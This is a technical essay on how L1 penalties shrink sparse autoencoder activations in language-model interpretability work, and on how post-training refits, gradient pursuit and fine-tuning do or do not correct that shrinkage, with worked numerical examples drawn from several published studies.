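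Suppose a feature has strength 5 whenever it is present, and interference produces the same encoder reading on another 0.1% of inputs, where the feature is absent. The latent must give the same activation in both cases, so the activation that minimises squared error is the average of the true strengths. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs, this average is 5 × 1/1.1, or about 4.5. If it is present on only 0.1%, the average is 2.5, which is half the true strength when the feature is present and 2.5 too high when it is absent.

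Wright and Sharkey raise this as a reason rare features may have especially low activations. The scale refit cannot detect it. In the example, the best multiplier is 1 for both latents, because their activations already minimise the squared error given what the encoder can distinguish. With an L1 penalty, the rarer latent's activation would be 2.5 − λ/2, and the refit would bring it back to 2.5 rather than 5. For the same reason, γ does not detect dilution. A multiplier of 1 shows only that rescaling the latent would not improve the reconstruction.

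Dilution does not explain why rare latents received the smallest multipliers at layer 5. Wright and Sharkey expected no relationship between frequency and the multipliers even with dilution, because fine-tuning the decoder does not repair dilution. If it did, rare latents would have received the largest multipliers.

### Evidence from larger SAEs

The recoveries of 6% and 16% come from one model with 70 million parameters, one penalty coefficient and one dictionary width, only four times the length of the activation vector. They would probably differ in other settings, because the possible gain depends on how severe the shrinkage is. At an aggregate cosine of 0.9, for example, dividing by γ reduces the squared error by 25% when γ is 0.72 but by only 1% when γ is 0.95. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured values of γ across this range.

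*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) later applied the method to wider dictionaries in GPT-2 Small. Its SAEs have 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of entries in the activation vector, and cover the outputs of all 12 attention layers and 24 points in the residual stream. After the L1 training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder and one multiplier per latent on reconstruction error alone. This closely follows Wright and Sharkey's decoder variant but does not test their recoveries, because the paper gives variance explained and loss only for the finished SAEs.

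Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had also removed latents that were very rare, had short decoder directions or never reached an activation of 1. They note that fine-tuning may repair some of the damage from pruning, so even a before-and-after comparison would not have separated that repair from the correction of shrinkage. Pruning first can also remove weak latents because of shrinkage itself. A latent whose true maximum is 1.3 but which the penalty has lowered to 0.9 would be removed before the multipliers could correct it.

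Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, adapted the idea to a larger model and a different purpose. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activation shared by both models and a separate decoder direction for each. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. In the L1 design, the penalty on a latent grows with the lengths of both its decoder directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink the latent's base direction to zero, making the latent look as if it belongs only to the chat model.

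To find such cases, they took the 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model and fitted a separate multiplier to each. The multiplier measures how much of the base model's reconstruction error the latent can explain using its chat direction. They divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model, fitted with the latent's own contribution left in the error. A ratio of 0 means the latent explains none of the base model's error. In the L1 crosscoder, the ratios reached about 0.5, while in a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 of 100 they were nearly zero.

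This is good evidence that the L1 penalty removes real contributions in a model with 2 billion parameters. But Minder and colleagues were looking for missing decoder directions, so their ratios do not measure how far the activations of ordinary latents fall short. They also fit each latent alone, so overlap between latents can affect the results. In a companion test on the reconstructions instead of the errors, they expected nonzero ratios even for latents that truly belong to one model, and used latents shared by both models as a reference.

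Fine-tuning can also improve an SAE for reasons other than correcting shrinkage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned finished SAEs to reduce the damage to the language model's predictions and found substantial gains for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so their gains must have another source. Wright and Sharkey's control does not test for this because it kept both the penalty and the original loss. Fine-tuning a penalty-free SAE with their decoder variant would show how much of the 24.1% is unrelated to shrinkage.

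Rajamanoharan and colleagues came closest to replicating the scale refit when they fitted a multiplier and a shift to frozen SAEs, but they used a one-layer model. Fine-tuning after training has since become less common in standard tools. SAELens, the library described in Decode Research's manual, dropped its fine-tuning settings in version 6, when it removed "rarely used and legacy options". Researchers who still correct shrunken activations after training can also do so input by input, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does, so that one multiplier doesn't have to suit every input.

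## Refitting each input's activations with the active latents held fixed

The refit in *Beyond SAEs* keeps the latents that an earlier step has activated and changes only their activations. Researchers can apply the same procedure, a fixed-set refit, to any trained SAE. They run the encoder on an input and record the active set S. They then freeze S and the decoder, and find the non-negative activations u that bring the reconstruction closest to the input:

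minimise ‖D_S u − (x − b_dec)‖² with every u_i ≥ 0

The refit omits the L1 penalty. Latents outside the active set S stay at zero, so the refit can deactivate latents but cannot activate new ones.

When every refitted activation is positive, the refit gives the ordinary least-squares solution. If the encoder found the best penalised activations, the refit adds back exactly what the penalty removed, so it works in cases where a single multiplier per latent fails. For a latent with true strengths of 1 and 5 but activations of 0.5 and 4.5, the refit recovers 1 and 5, while the best multiplier gave 0.56 and 5.05. For latent A, whose activation was 4.49 when it fired alone and 5.37 when it fired with B and C, the refit recovers 5 both times.

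### Solving the problem

*Beyond SAEs* uses projected gradient descent to refit the activations. The method starts from the shrunken activations, takes a small step that lowers the squared error, sets any negative activation to zero, and repeats. It refits during training because shrunken activations would understate the selected latents' contributions during decoder updates.

For someone who only wants to measure a finished SAE, an exact solver removes the question of when to stop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, give a detailed recipe:

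1. Subtract b_dec from x to get y, and collect the decoder directions in S as the columns of D_S.
2. Run the non-negative least-squares solver from SciPy, a Python library, in 64-bit precision with a limit of 3|S| iterations, where |S| is the number of active latents.
3. Solve the same problem again and require identical activations.
4. Check that the result satisfies the conditions for a minimum, to a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.
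5. Discard activations of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, and check that the squared error is still no larger than the encoder's.

If the solver does not converge or a numerical check fails, they treat the refit as unavailable for that input.

The conditions in step 4 use q = D_Sᵀ(D_S u − y), which is half the slope of the squared error with respect to each activation. At the minimum, every latent must have u_i ≥ 0, q_i ≥ 0 and u_i·q_i = 0. So a small change in the activation of a latent that stays active does not affect the error, and raising an activation that ends at zero would not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues divide any violations by the scale of the activations and inputs before applying the tolerance.

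These conditions also make the residual perpendicular to the latents' total contribution on every input. After a refit, the relative reconstruction bias γ, computed with b_dec subtracted, is therefore exactly 1 regardless of the dictionary's quality, so it can't be used as an independent check on the refitted activations.

### Gao and colleagues' test

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) uses the refit to test whether TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage. These SAEs keep the k largest activations on each input and have no L1 penalty. If the refit raises activations in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, the L1 penalty is the likely cause of the shrinkage.

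The L1-trained SAEs, which the paper calls ReLU autoencoders, read the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their penalty coefficients ranged from 0.0017 to 0.017, and each input vector had length one. For both kinds of SAE, Gao and colleagues held the decoder and each input's set of active latents fixed, then refitted the activations by projected gradient descent. They cite earlier versions of the procedure in signal processing and statistics, including the relaxed lasso.

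In the ReLU SAEs, the refit raised activations on average. In the TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. Squared error and next-token loss improved noticeably in both. The refitted ReLU SAEs still did worse than the TopK SAEs, so better activations closed only part of the gap between the designs.

Gao and colleagues show the sizes of these changes only in plots, but we can estimate them roughly from the theory. With inputs of length one and the loss as printed, the predicted deficit for one latent is between 0.00085 and 0.0085, depending on the penalty. Gao and colleagues make several of their comparisons at an L0 of 128. If an input consists of 128 orthogonal latents of equal strength, each has a strength of 0.088, and the refit would raise the activations by 1% with the weakest penalty and 11% with the strongest. Real active sets mix strong and weak latents,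 and the weak ones would gain a larger percentage.

### A reproduction on toy data

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small synthetic model and reported the sizes. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training gave more weight to some features than to others, and the model learned to represent 22 of the 32.

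Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors, then refitted the activations of an L1-trained SAE and a TopK SAE with similar L0 on 5,000 held-out vectors.

| SAE | L0 | Fall in squared error | Average change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

A rise of 22.5% means that the L1-trained SAE's activations were about 18% below their refitted values. The TopK SAE's activations did not change on average, but its error still fell by almost two thirds. Anyone judging by the error alone would conclude that both SAEs had severe shrinkage.

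The two columns can disagree because the fall in error depends on the squares of the changes, and squaring removes their sign. If no refitted activation ends at zero, the error on an input falls by

(u − f)ᵀD_SᵀD_S(u − f)

which for orthogonal latents is the sum of (u_i − f_i)². Suppose two orthogonal latents both have a best activation of 5. If the encoder gives 4 and 4, the refit lowers the error by 2 and raises the average activation by 25%. If the encoder gives 4 and 6, the error also falls by 2, but the average stays the same. Only the first case looks like shrinkage.

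The refit can't increase the error, because the original activations are one of the possible solutions. Bal attributes the TopK SAE's improvement to training that stopped short of an exact solution. Longer training would not remove the improvement entirely, because no single linear map gives the best activations on every input when latents overlap. A refit will therefore reduce the error of almost any trained SAE, whether or not it was trained with a sparsity penalty, so the evidence for shrinkage is the sign of the average change in activations.

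Averaging the percentage changes makes random errors look like mild shrinkage. In the second case above, the changes are +25% and −17%, which average to +4% even though the encoder's errors cancel. It is therefore better to compare the mean activation before and after the refit. Bal's −0.05% for the TopK SAE suggests a comparison of means, because large random errors would have made an average of percentages clearly positive.

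The 91.2% reduction is probably weak evidence about language models. Before any refit, Bal's L1-trained SAEs had an average squared error of 0.0143 over three training runs, and the TopK SAEs had 0.0106. Reducing these by the percentages in the table gives about 0.0013 and 0.0037, which would put the L1-trained SAE well ahead. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the L1-trained SAE still trailed the TopK SAE after the refit. The calculation is rough because the percentages are given without a spread across runs, but a refit is unusually free to reduce error in such a small space.

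### Overfitting to a single input

The scale refit learns one number per latent from millions of inputs, whereas a fixed-set refit learns a new number for every active latent on each input and is evaluated on that same input. Bal's 5,000 vectors were new to the SAE, but the fixed-set refit could still overfit them.

Suppose all of an SAE's activations are exactly right, and the remaining error is random noise spread evenly over the n dimensions of x. Refitting the k active latents by least squares would still move every activation away from its true value, because the refit absorbs the part of the noise that lies in the k active directions. This would reduce the squared error by a fraction k/n on average, which is half for 4 active latents in 8 dimensions and 17% for 128 active latents in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

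The average change is less affected by noise, because noise that is independent of the active set pushes activations up as often as down, and these changes cancel over many inputs. A TopK SAE with the same L0 is a further check, because its refit adjusts the same number of activations.

In a real SAE, the noise helps determine which latents fire, so it is not independent of the active set. Suppose a feature is absent, but other features produce a component of 0.8 along its latent's direction. At Wright and Sharkey's settings, where the predicted deficit is 0.512, the penalised activation is 0.29. The refit raises it to 0.8, although the feature's true strength is zero. The average rise therefore measures how much the penalty lowered the activations of latents that fired, not how far those activations were from the true strengths. When a latent fires for an absent feature, the penalty brings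 its activation closer to the true strength of zero.

Experiments on data with known features confirm that better reconstruction can come with worse decomposition. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several SAE designs on vectors built from known features, and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how tightly the features were packed. The matching pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. As the packing became tighter, it explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the true features less well in both direction and firing. The other designs explained less variance under the same conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the matching pursuit SAE's more flexible encoder was fitting accidental overlaps between features.

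A fixed-set refit has less room to do this, since it cannot choose latents. The k/n calculation shows that it still has some.

### Nearly parallel directions

Individual refitted activations become unreliable when two active latents point in almost the same direction. For example, suppose the latents' directions d₁ and d₂ have a cosine of 0.99, and x = 5d₁ + 5d₂, which has a length of about 10. A disturbance of length 0.5 is then added to x in the direction of d₁ − d₂. Because d₁ − d₂ is only 0.14 long, reproducing the disturbance takes 3.5 more units of d₁ and 3.5 fewer units of d₂. The refitted activations are therefore 8.5 and 1.5 instead of 5 and 5.

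A disturbance of length 1, which changes the input by 10%, would require the second activation to be negative. The constraint holds it at zero, which switches that latent off, and the first activation doubles to 10.

The two activations still add up to 10, so the average over both latents has barely changed. Averaging only over the latents that remain active would give 10 instead of 5, which would look like a large correction for shrinkage. It is safer to average over the original active set, counting any latent that the refit switches off as zero.

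SAEs for language models contain latents with similar meanings that fire together. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of research notes from 2024, describes an SAE for GPT-2 XL in which two latents for "wedding" were active on the same token, with strengths of 63 and 37. If their decoder directions are close, a refit could shift much of that strength from one to the other with little effect on the reconstruction. Someone studying either latent alone would then see a large change that the penalty did not cause.

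When the active directions are linearly dependent, as they must be if more latents fire than x has entries, many different sets of activations can give the same best reconstruction. The L1 penalty is lowest for the set with the smallest sum. The refit has no such penalty, so the activations it returns may depend on the solver and its starting point.

Even for well-separated latents, different sets of activations can have the same reconstruction error. If the refit gives u and the encoder gave f, then 2u − f, which is equally far from u on the other side, has the same error as f, provided that all the activations in u are positive. An SAE whose activations are all 20% too high therefore reconstructs an input exactly as well as one whose activations are all 20% too low. Zhang and colleagues constructed alternative activations of this general kind for SAEs on Gemma and Llama models. They used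 only the encoder's active latents, kept every activation non-negative, and allowed no more error than the encoder's activations did, within a small numerical tolerance.

### How inference-time optimisation differs

Inference-time optimisation keeps a trained SAE's dictionary but discards its encoder, and searches for both the active latents and their activations for each input. A fixed-set refit holds the active latents fixed and searches only for their activations. Gao and colleagues note this difference, which matters because the two procedures are easy to mistake for the same measurement.

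Google DeepMind used an algorithm called gradient pursuit for the search. It begins with no active latents and treats the whole input as unexplained. At each step it

1. finds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the unexplained part, and adds it to the active set;
2. adjusts all the active latents' activations together, by one gradient step of the best possible size;
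3. sets any negative activations to zero and recomputes the unexplained part.

The search stops after a chosen number of steps, which sets the L0. An older algorithm, matching pursuit, leaves earlier activations unchanged when it adds a latent. This causes errors when directions overlap, because the new latent may account for part of what an earlier one already explained.

On SAEs for a one-layer model, gradient pursuit usually recovered clearly more of the language model's loss than the original encoders at the same L0. This gain doesn't measure shrinkage, because the algorithm also chose different latents. For one latent in an SAE with an L0 of about 40, the two methods' activations matched closely when the latent was strongly active but were barely correlated when it was weakly active.

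Comparing average activations would not isolate shrinkage either. Google DeepMind found that encoders often produce many small activations that contribute little to the reconstruction, while the smallest activation from gradient pursuit is often far larger. Replacing several weak latents with a few strong ones raises the average activation even if no penalty had shrunk any of them. Holding the active set fixed means comparing two activations of the same latent on the same input.

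### Synthetic data with known strengths

A refit compares an activation with the value that best reconstructs the input. On synthetic data, researchers can compare the activation with the true strength used to generate the input, which would reveal errors that the refit shares with the encoder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark already provides suitable data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active on a typical input. The feature directions have length one, so feature strengths are in the same units as latent activations, and because the data are generated, every true strength is known. The main scores measure variance explained, how closely decoder directions match the true ones, and how accurately latents detect when features are present, but none compares activations with true strengths.

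The toolkit has a score called shrinkage, but its documentation, from Decode Research, defines the score as the norm ratio. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, so even a well-scaled SAE without a penalty would score below 1.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also generates inputs from a known dictionary and known strengths. It draws the non-zero strengths from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative. An ordinary SAE can't give a latent a negative activation, so it would need a second latent pointing the opposite way to represent these strengths. Data with only positive strengths are easier to interpret in a test of shrinkage.

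One could test this directly by matching each latent to the true feature with the closest direction, then averaging the difference between the latent's activation and the feature's strength over the inputs where both are active. Doing this before and after a refit would show whether the refit brings activations closer to the true strengths or overshoots them. The same calculation on a TopK SAE would give a baseline for errors unrelated to the penalty. There still seems to be no published benchmark that reports these numbers.

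Such a benchmark would have to leave out latents without a good match. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the inputs combine 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs have the correct number of latents and the correct L0. Three SAE designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A refit would improve those reconstructions too, but most of the latents don't match a known feature, so there is no true strength to compare their activations with.

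Matching latents to features also has to take the sign of the direction into account. Bal's TopK SAE had a latent closely aligned with each of the 22 represented features when the sign was ignored. In a retrained version, two of the matches had a cosine below −0.999, so the latent pointed almost exactly opposite to the feature and never fired when that feature appeared alone. Counting these zero activations as shrinkage would attribute the error to a penalty that this SAE doesn't have.

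## Why correcting the scale recovers only part of the lost fidelity

A reconstruction can have the wrong length or point in the wrong direction, and rescaling fixes only the length. Since γ = R/C, the squared error as a fraction of the mean squared input norm, 1 + R² − 2RC, splits into two terms:

normalised squared error = (1 − C²) + C²(1 − γ)²

The first term depends only on C, the aggregate cosine between the reconstructions and their inputs. Dividing every reconstruction by γ removes the second term but leaves C unchanged.

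The second term is usually small because it contains the square of 1 − γ. With C = 0.9, the first term is 19%. At γ = 0.8, the second term adds 3.2%, so rescaling reduces the total error by 15%. At γ = 0.9, it adds 0.8%, and rescaling reduces the error by only 4%. Rescaling removes most of the error only if C is very close to 1.

| C | γ | First term | Second term | Reduction from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
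| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 19% | 3.2% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 66% |
| 0.998 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 91% |

The first term also includes some magnitude errors. In the earlier example with x = 5d₁ + 3d₂ and x̂ = 4d₁ + 4d₂, γ is 1, so the whole error is in the first term even though both decoder directions are correct. A refit with one multiplier per latent, or with new activations for each input, can therefore reduce the first term too. Neither refit can correct a wrong decoder direction or add a latent that the encoder failed to activate.

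### From 91% in a toy model to 6% in Pythia-70m

Bal's refit removed 91% of an L1-trained SAE's squared error, while Wright and Sharkey's removed 6% with multipliers alone and 9% with multipliers and retraining the decoder. Neither source compares the two results, so what follows is a rough calculation from their published figures.

Bal's dictionary has 128 directions in 8 dimensions, so a few of them can closely approximate almost any input. The refit raised activations by 22.5%, which implies a γ of about 0.82 if all activations were too low by the same proportion. At that γ, a single scaling factor would remove 91% of the error only if C were about 0.998.

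The size of the error also suggests a high C. If the directions of the 22 represented features have length one, the mean squared input norm is about 0.37. The average squared error of 0.0143 is about 4% of that, so the first term cannot exceed 4%.

In Pythia-70m, fine-tuning without the penalty should bring γ to 1, so the norm ratio after fine-tuning approximates C, and the ratio before fine-tuning divided by the ratio after it approximates γ. For layers 2 to 5, these estimates give a first term of 10% to 15% and a second term of only 0.4% to 0.7%. Rescaling by one factor would then remove 3% to 6% of the error, close to the 6% that Wright and Sharkey measured for the multipliers over all six layers.

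So most of the toy SAE's error comes from wrong magnitudes, while most of the error in Pythia-70m probably comes from missing latents or wrong directions. The toy SAE also shrinks activations more, but that matters less, because with a γ of 0.82 and a first term of 12%, rescaling would still remove only about a fifth of the error.

Bal's refit also had more freedom, since it fitted new activations to every input. It removed 65% of a TopK SAE's error without changing that SAE's average activation. If it also removed 65% of the L1-trained SAE's error that did not come from overall scale, then overall scale would account for 75% of the L1-trained SAE's error. The refit's extra freedom would account for the other 16 points of the 91% it removed.

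Even 75% may be too high for a single factor, because γ depends mostly on strong activations, which shrink proportionally less than weak ones.

### Layers 1 and 6 of Pythia-70m

The norm ratio is a poor predictor of how much an SAE will gain from fine-tuning. Wright and Sharkey's appendix lists each layer's squared error and perplexity before and after they retrained the multipliers and decoder. In layer 1, where reconstructions had 0.887 times the norm of their inputs, the squared error fell by 3%. In layer 6, where the ratio was 0.995, it fell by 12%, the largest reduction of any layer.

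The table compares these reductions with the share that one factor should remove, using the same approximations for C and γ. The last column is also an estimate, because the appendix does not list the untouched model's perplexity. The average reduction of 24.1% in the perplexity gap implies a value of about 40.

| Layer | Predicted reduction in squared error from one factor | Actual reduction in squared error | Estimated reduction in perplexity gap |
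|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 3% | 28% |
| 2 | 6% | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 6 | about 0% | 12% | 35% |

Layer 1 is puzzling because retraining the multipliers and decoder can do anything that a single factor can, so if the fine-tuning converged, it should have reduced the squared error by at least as much as one factor would. The likely explanation is that the mean norm ratio counts all inputs equally, while squared error depends mostly on inputs with large norms. If layer 1's SAE already reconstructed those inputs at nearly the right length and shrank the many shorter ones, fine-tuning would raise the average ratio by 10% and barely change the squared error. The large improvement in perplexity fits this explanation, since perplexity also counts every token equally.

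In layer 6, both causes mentioned earlier, rotated decoder directions and errors that cancel between latents, could have contributed. About 81 latents are active per input, so errors have many opportunities to cancel. Reconstructions may also have been too long for some inputs and too short for others, which the average ratio would hide.

Wright and Sharkey plot the error reduction from multipliers alone for each layer, which helps separate rotation from rescaling, but they give exact numbers only as averages. On average, the multipliers achieved about two thirds of the full reduction in squared error. If that proportion held in layer 6, the multipliers would have removed about 8% of its error, even though its norm ratio barely indicated a problem.

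### Why perplexity improved more than squared error

In Wright and Sharkey's averages, the percentage reduction in the perplexity gap was two to three times that in the squared error, both with the multipliers alone and with the decoder retrained. Part of the difference arises because perplexity is exponential in the loss, so when the loss gap is large, a given percentage reduction in it produces a larger percentage reduction in the perplexity gap. With an untouched perplexity of 40, the average 24% reduction in the perplexity gap corresponds to a reduction of about 19% in the loss gap, which is still twice the 9% reduction in squared error.

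How inputs are weighted probably explains some of the rest. Correcting a constant deficit helps short inputs most, so it would improve the model's predictions on many tokens whose errors add little to the total squared error.

The language model is also more sensitive to some errors than to others. Each block of Pythia-70m normalises the residual stream before using it, which cancels any uniform change in length. After layer 6, only a final normalisation and the output weights remain, so lengthening all of that layer's reconstructions by 10% would have essentially no effect on the predictions. The estimated 35% reduction in layer 6's perplexity gap must therefore come from changes in the direction of the reconstructions. Unequal multipliers can change the direction because they alter the balance between latents and between the latents and the offset b_dec.

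GPT-2 Small shows the same insensitivity to length. Scaling its residual-stream activations down to the norms of their SAE reconstructions barely changes its predictions, while substituting the reconstructions changes them far more. Scaling the reconstructions up to the original activations' norms makes the predictions slightly worse still. Some worsening is expected, because those norms are larger than the ones that minimise squared error.

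Squared error can track loss more closely for other kinds of error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear map can predict from the input and a remainder. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than expected. These SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the experiment does not show how much shrinkage raises the model's loss.

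A different training objective can almost completely separate reconstruction accuracy from the effect on the language model's loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output matched the directions of the original activations much less closely than ordinary SAEs that caused similar increases in loss, though the ordinary SAEs needed a significantly higher L0 to do so. A small reduction in squared error can therefore lower the language model's loss a lot if it affects the components that later layers use.

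### Correcting the magnitudes of a frozen SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested directly whether shrinkage explains why L1-trained SAEs perform worse than Gated ones. They trained L1 SAEs on the neuron activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and froze them. They then learned a multiplier exp(r_i) and a shift b_i for each latent:

f_i(x) = ReLU(exp(r_i)·w_i·(x − b_dec) + b_i) if the original latent is active, and 0 otherwise

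Here w_i is the latent's original encoder weight vector. The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but its encoder and decoder directions and its active sets all come from L1 training.

Unlike the scale refit, this correction can undo a constant deficit, because the shift changes a latent's magnitude without changing when it fires.

The correction brought γ to about 1 but raised loss recovered only slightly. Gated SAEs still recovered much more across the range of L0 tested. Since the correction could change only the magnitudes, Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions. They suggest that the L1 penalty leads to poor directions that rescaling cannot fix.

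Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width in this experiment, so unequal dictionary widths do not explain the gap (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, conference version).

They also suggest that the many weak activations in L1-trained SAEs could contribute to the gap. Pruning these activations after training takes little compute and might close some of it. The frozen correction keeps them all, so it cannot test this.

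The L1 penalty could distort the decoder directions. Suppose two orthogonal features both have strength 5 on an input. With the correct directions, the activations needed to reconstruct the input add up to 10. If each direction tilts 20 degrees towards the other, two activations of 3.9 reconstruct the same input exactly, and the penalty is 22% lower.

The tilt causes an error when one of the features appears alone. The feature's latent now points 20 degrees away from it, so even the best activation leaves 12% of the squared norm unexplained. Training would have to balance this error against the lower penalty, and the incentive to tilt would be strongest for features that often appear together.

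When both features are present, the activations are 22% below the true strengths even though the reconstruction is perfect. The norm ratio and γ are both 1 on that input, and neither refit would change anything. Comparing the activations with known true strengths would reveal the deficit.

### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used inference-time optimisation to compare the dictionaries of Gated and L1-trained SAEs without their encoders, running gradient pursuit on the decoder directions.

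Gated dictionaries had a small but consistent advantage at most target values of L0. The best L1-trained dictionary performed about as well as the best Gated one, but its SAE had a training L0 of about 99, compared with about 20 for the Gated SAE. Surprisingly, dictionaries from SAEs with a training L0 of about 100 did better than those from SAEs with a training L0 of about 10, even when the search could use only 10 latents per input.

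We would expect this if a strong penalty distorts the decoder directions. The evidence is not conclusive, because a weaker penalty also lets each latent fire on more inputs and so learn from more examples. Another explanation, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is that the many weak activations in L1-trained SAEs inflate their training L0. An SAE listed with an L0 of 100 may rely on far fewer latents for most of its reconstruction.

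Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit improved the L1-trained SAEs more than the Gated ones, and the multiplier and shift did not account for the difference. Because the best dictionaries are so close in quality, much of the remaining gap on GELU-1L probably comes from which latents the L1-trained encoders activate. A fixed-set refit would not remove that part of the error, because it keeps the same active latents.

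### What retraining the whole SAE adds

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* fine-tunes all of an SAE's weights instead of keeping the directions frozen. It first trains the SAE on squared error in the usual way, then adds the KL divergence to the loss and fine-tunes for 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run. The KL divergence measures how much the language model's predicted probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The method rescales the KL term for each batch so that it contributes as much to the loss as the squared error does.

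On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this fine-tuning reduced the gap in cross-entropy loss by 20% to 50%. The fine-tuned SAEs usually matched or beat SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start, in about half the time. The exception was a very sparse SAE with 20 active latents per input, whose fine-tuning had not fully converged.

On a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a rank-2 adapter, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of the gain from the full fine-tuning. Small trainable layers placed after the SAE achieved about 60%, but added almost nothing to an SAE that had already been fully fine-tuned. The methods therefore seem to correct largely the same error.

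That error is unlikely to be in the overall scale, because the SAE in these tests had no L1 penalty. A rank-2 adapter also cannot rescale a whole decoder. Multiplying the decoder matrix by 1.1 means adding a tenth of it to itself, and that tenth has far more than two independent directions. Such an adapter could more easily fix a few poorly reconstructed directions that matter to the model's predictions.

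The results for ReLU SAEs do not isolate shrinkage either, because their L1 penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may even have increased the shrinkage, because the combined loss gives squared error half its usual weight and the length of the residual stream has little effect on later layers. If length had no effect on the KL term, the predicted deficit for a single latent would double from λ/2 to λ. Measuring γ before and after fine-tuning would show whether shrinkage increased.

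Lower loss did not reliably make the latents more useful. On the SAEBench tests, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved substantially at matching individual latents to known concepts and at changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, but they got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less and in a different pattern.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* proposes two explanations for the difference between the designs. ReLU SAEs may gain more because their reconstructions start out worse, or because shrinkage led them to learn less faithful features. The experiments test neither explanation. Repeating the fine-tuning on L1-trained SAEs whose magnitudes had already been corrected would help distinguish them, since any remaining gain could not come from overall scale.
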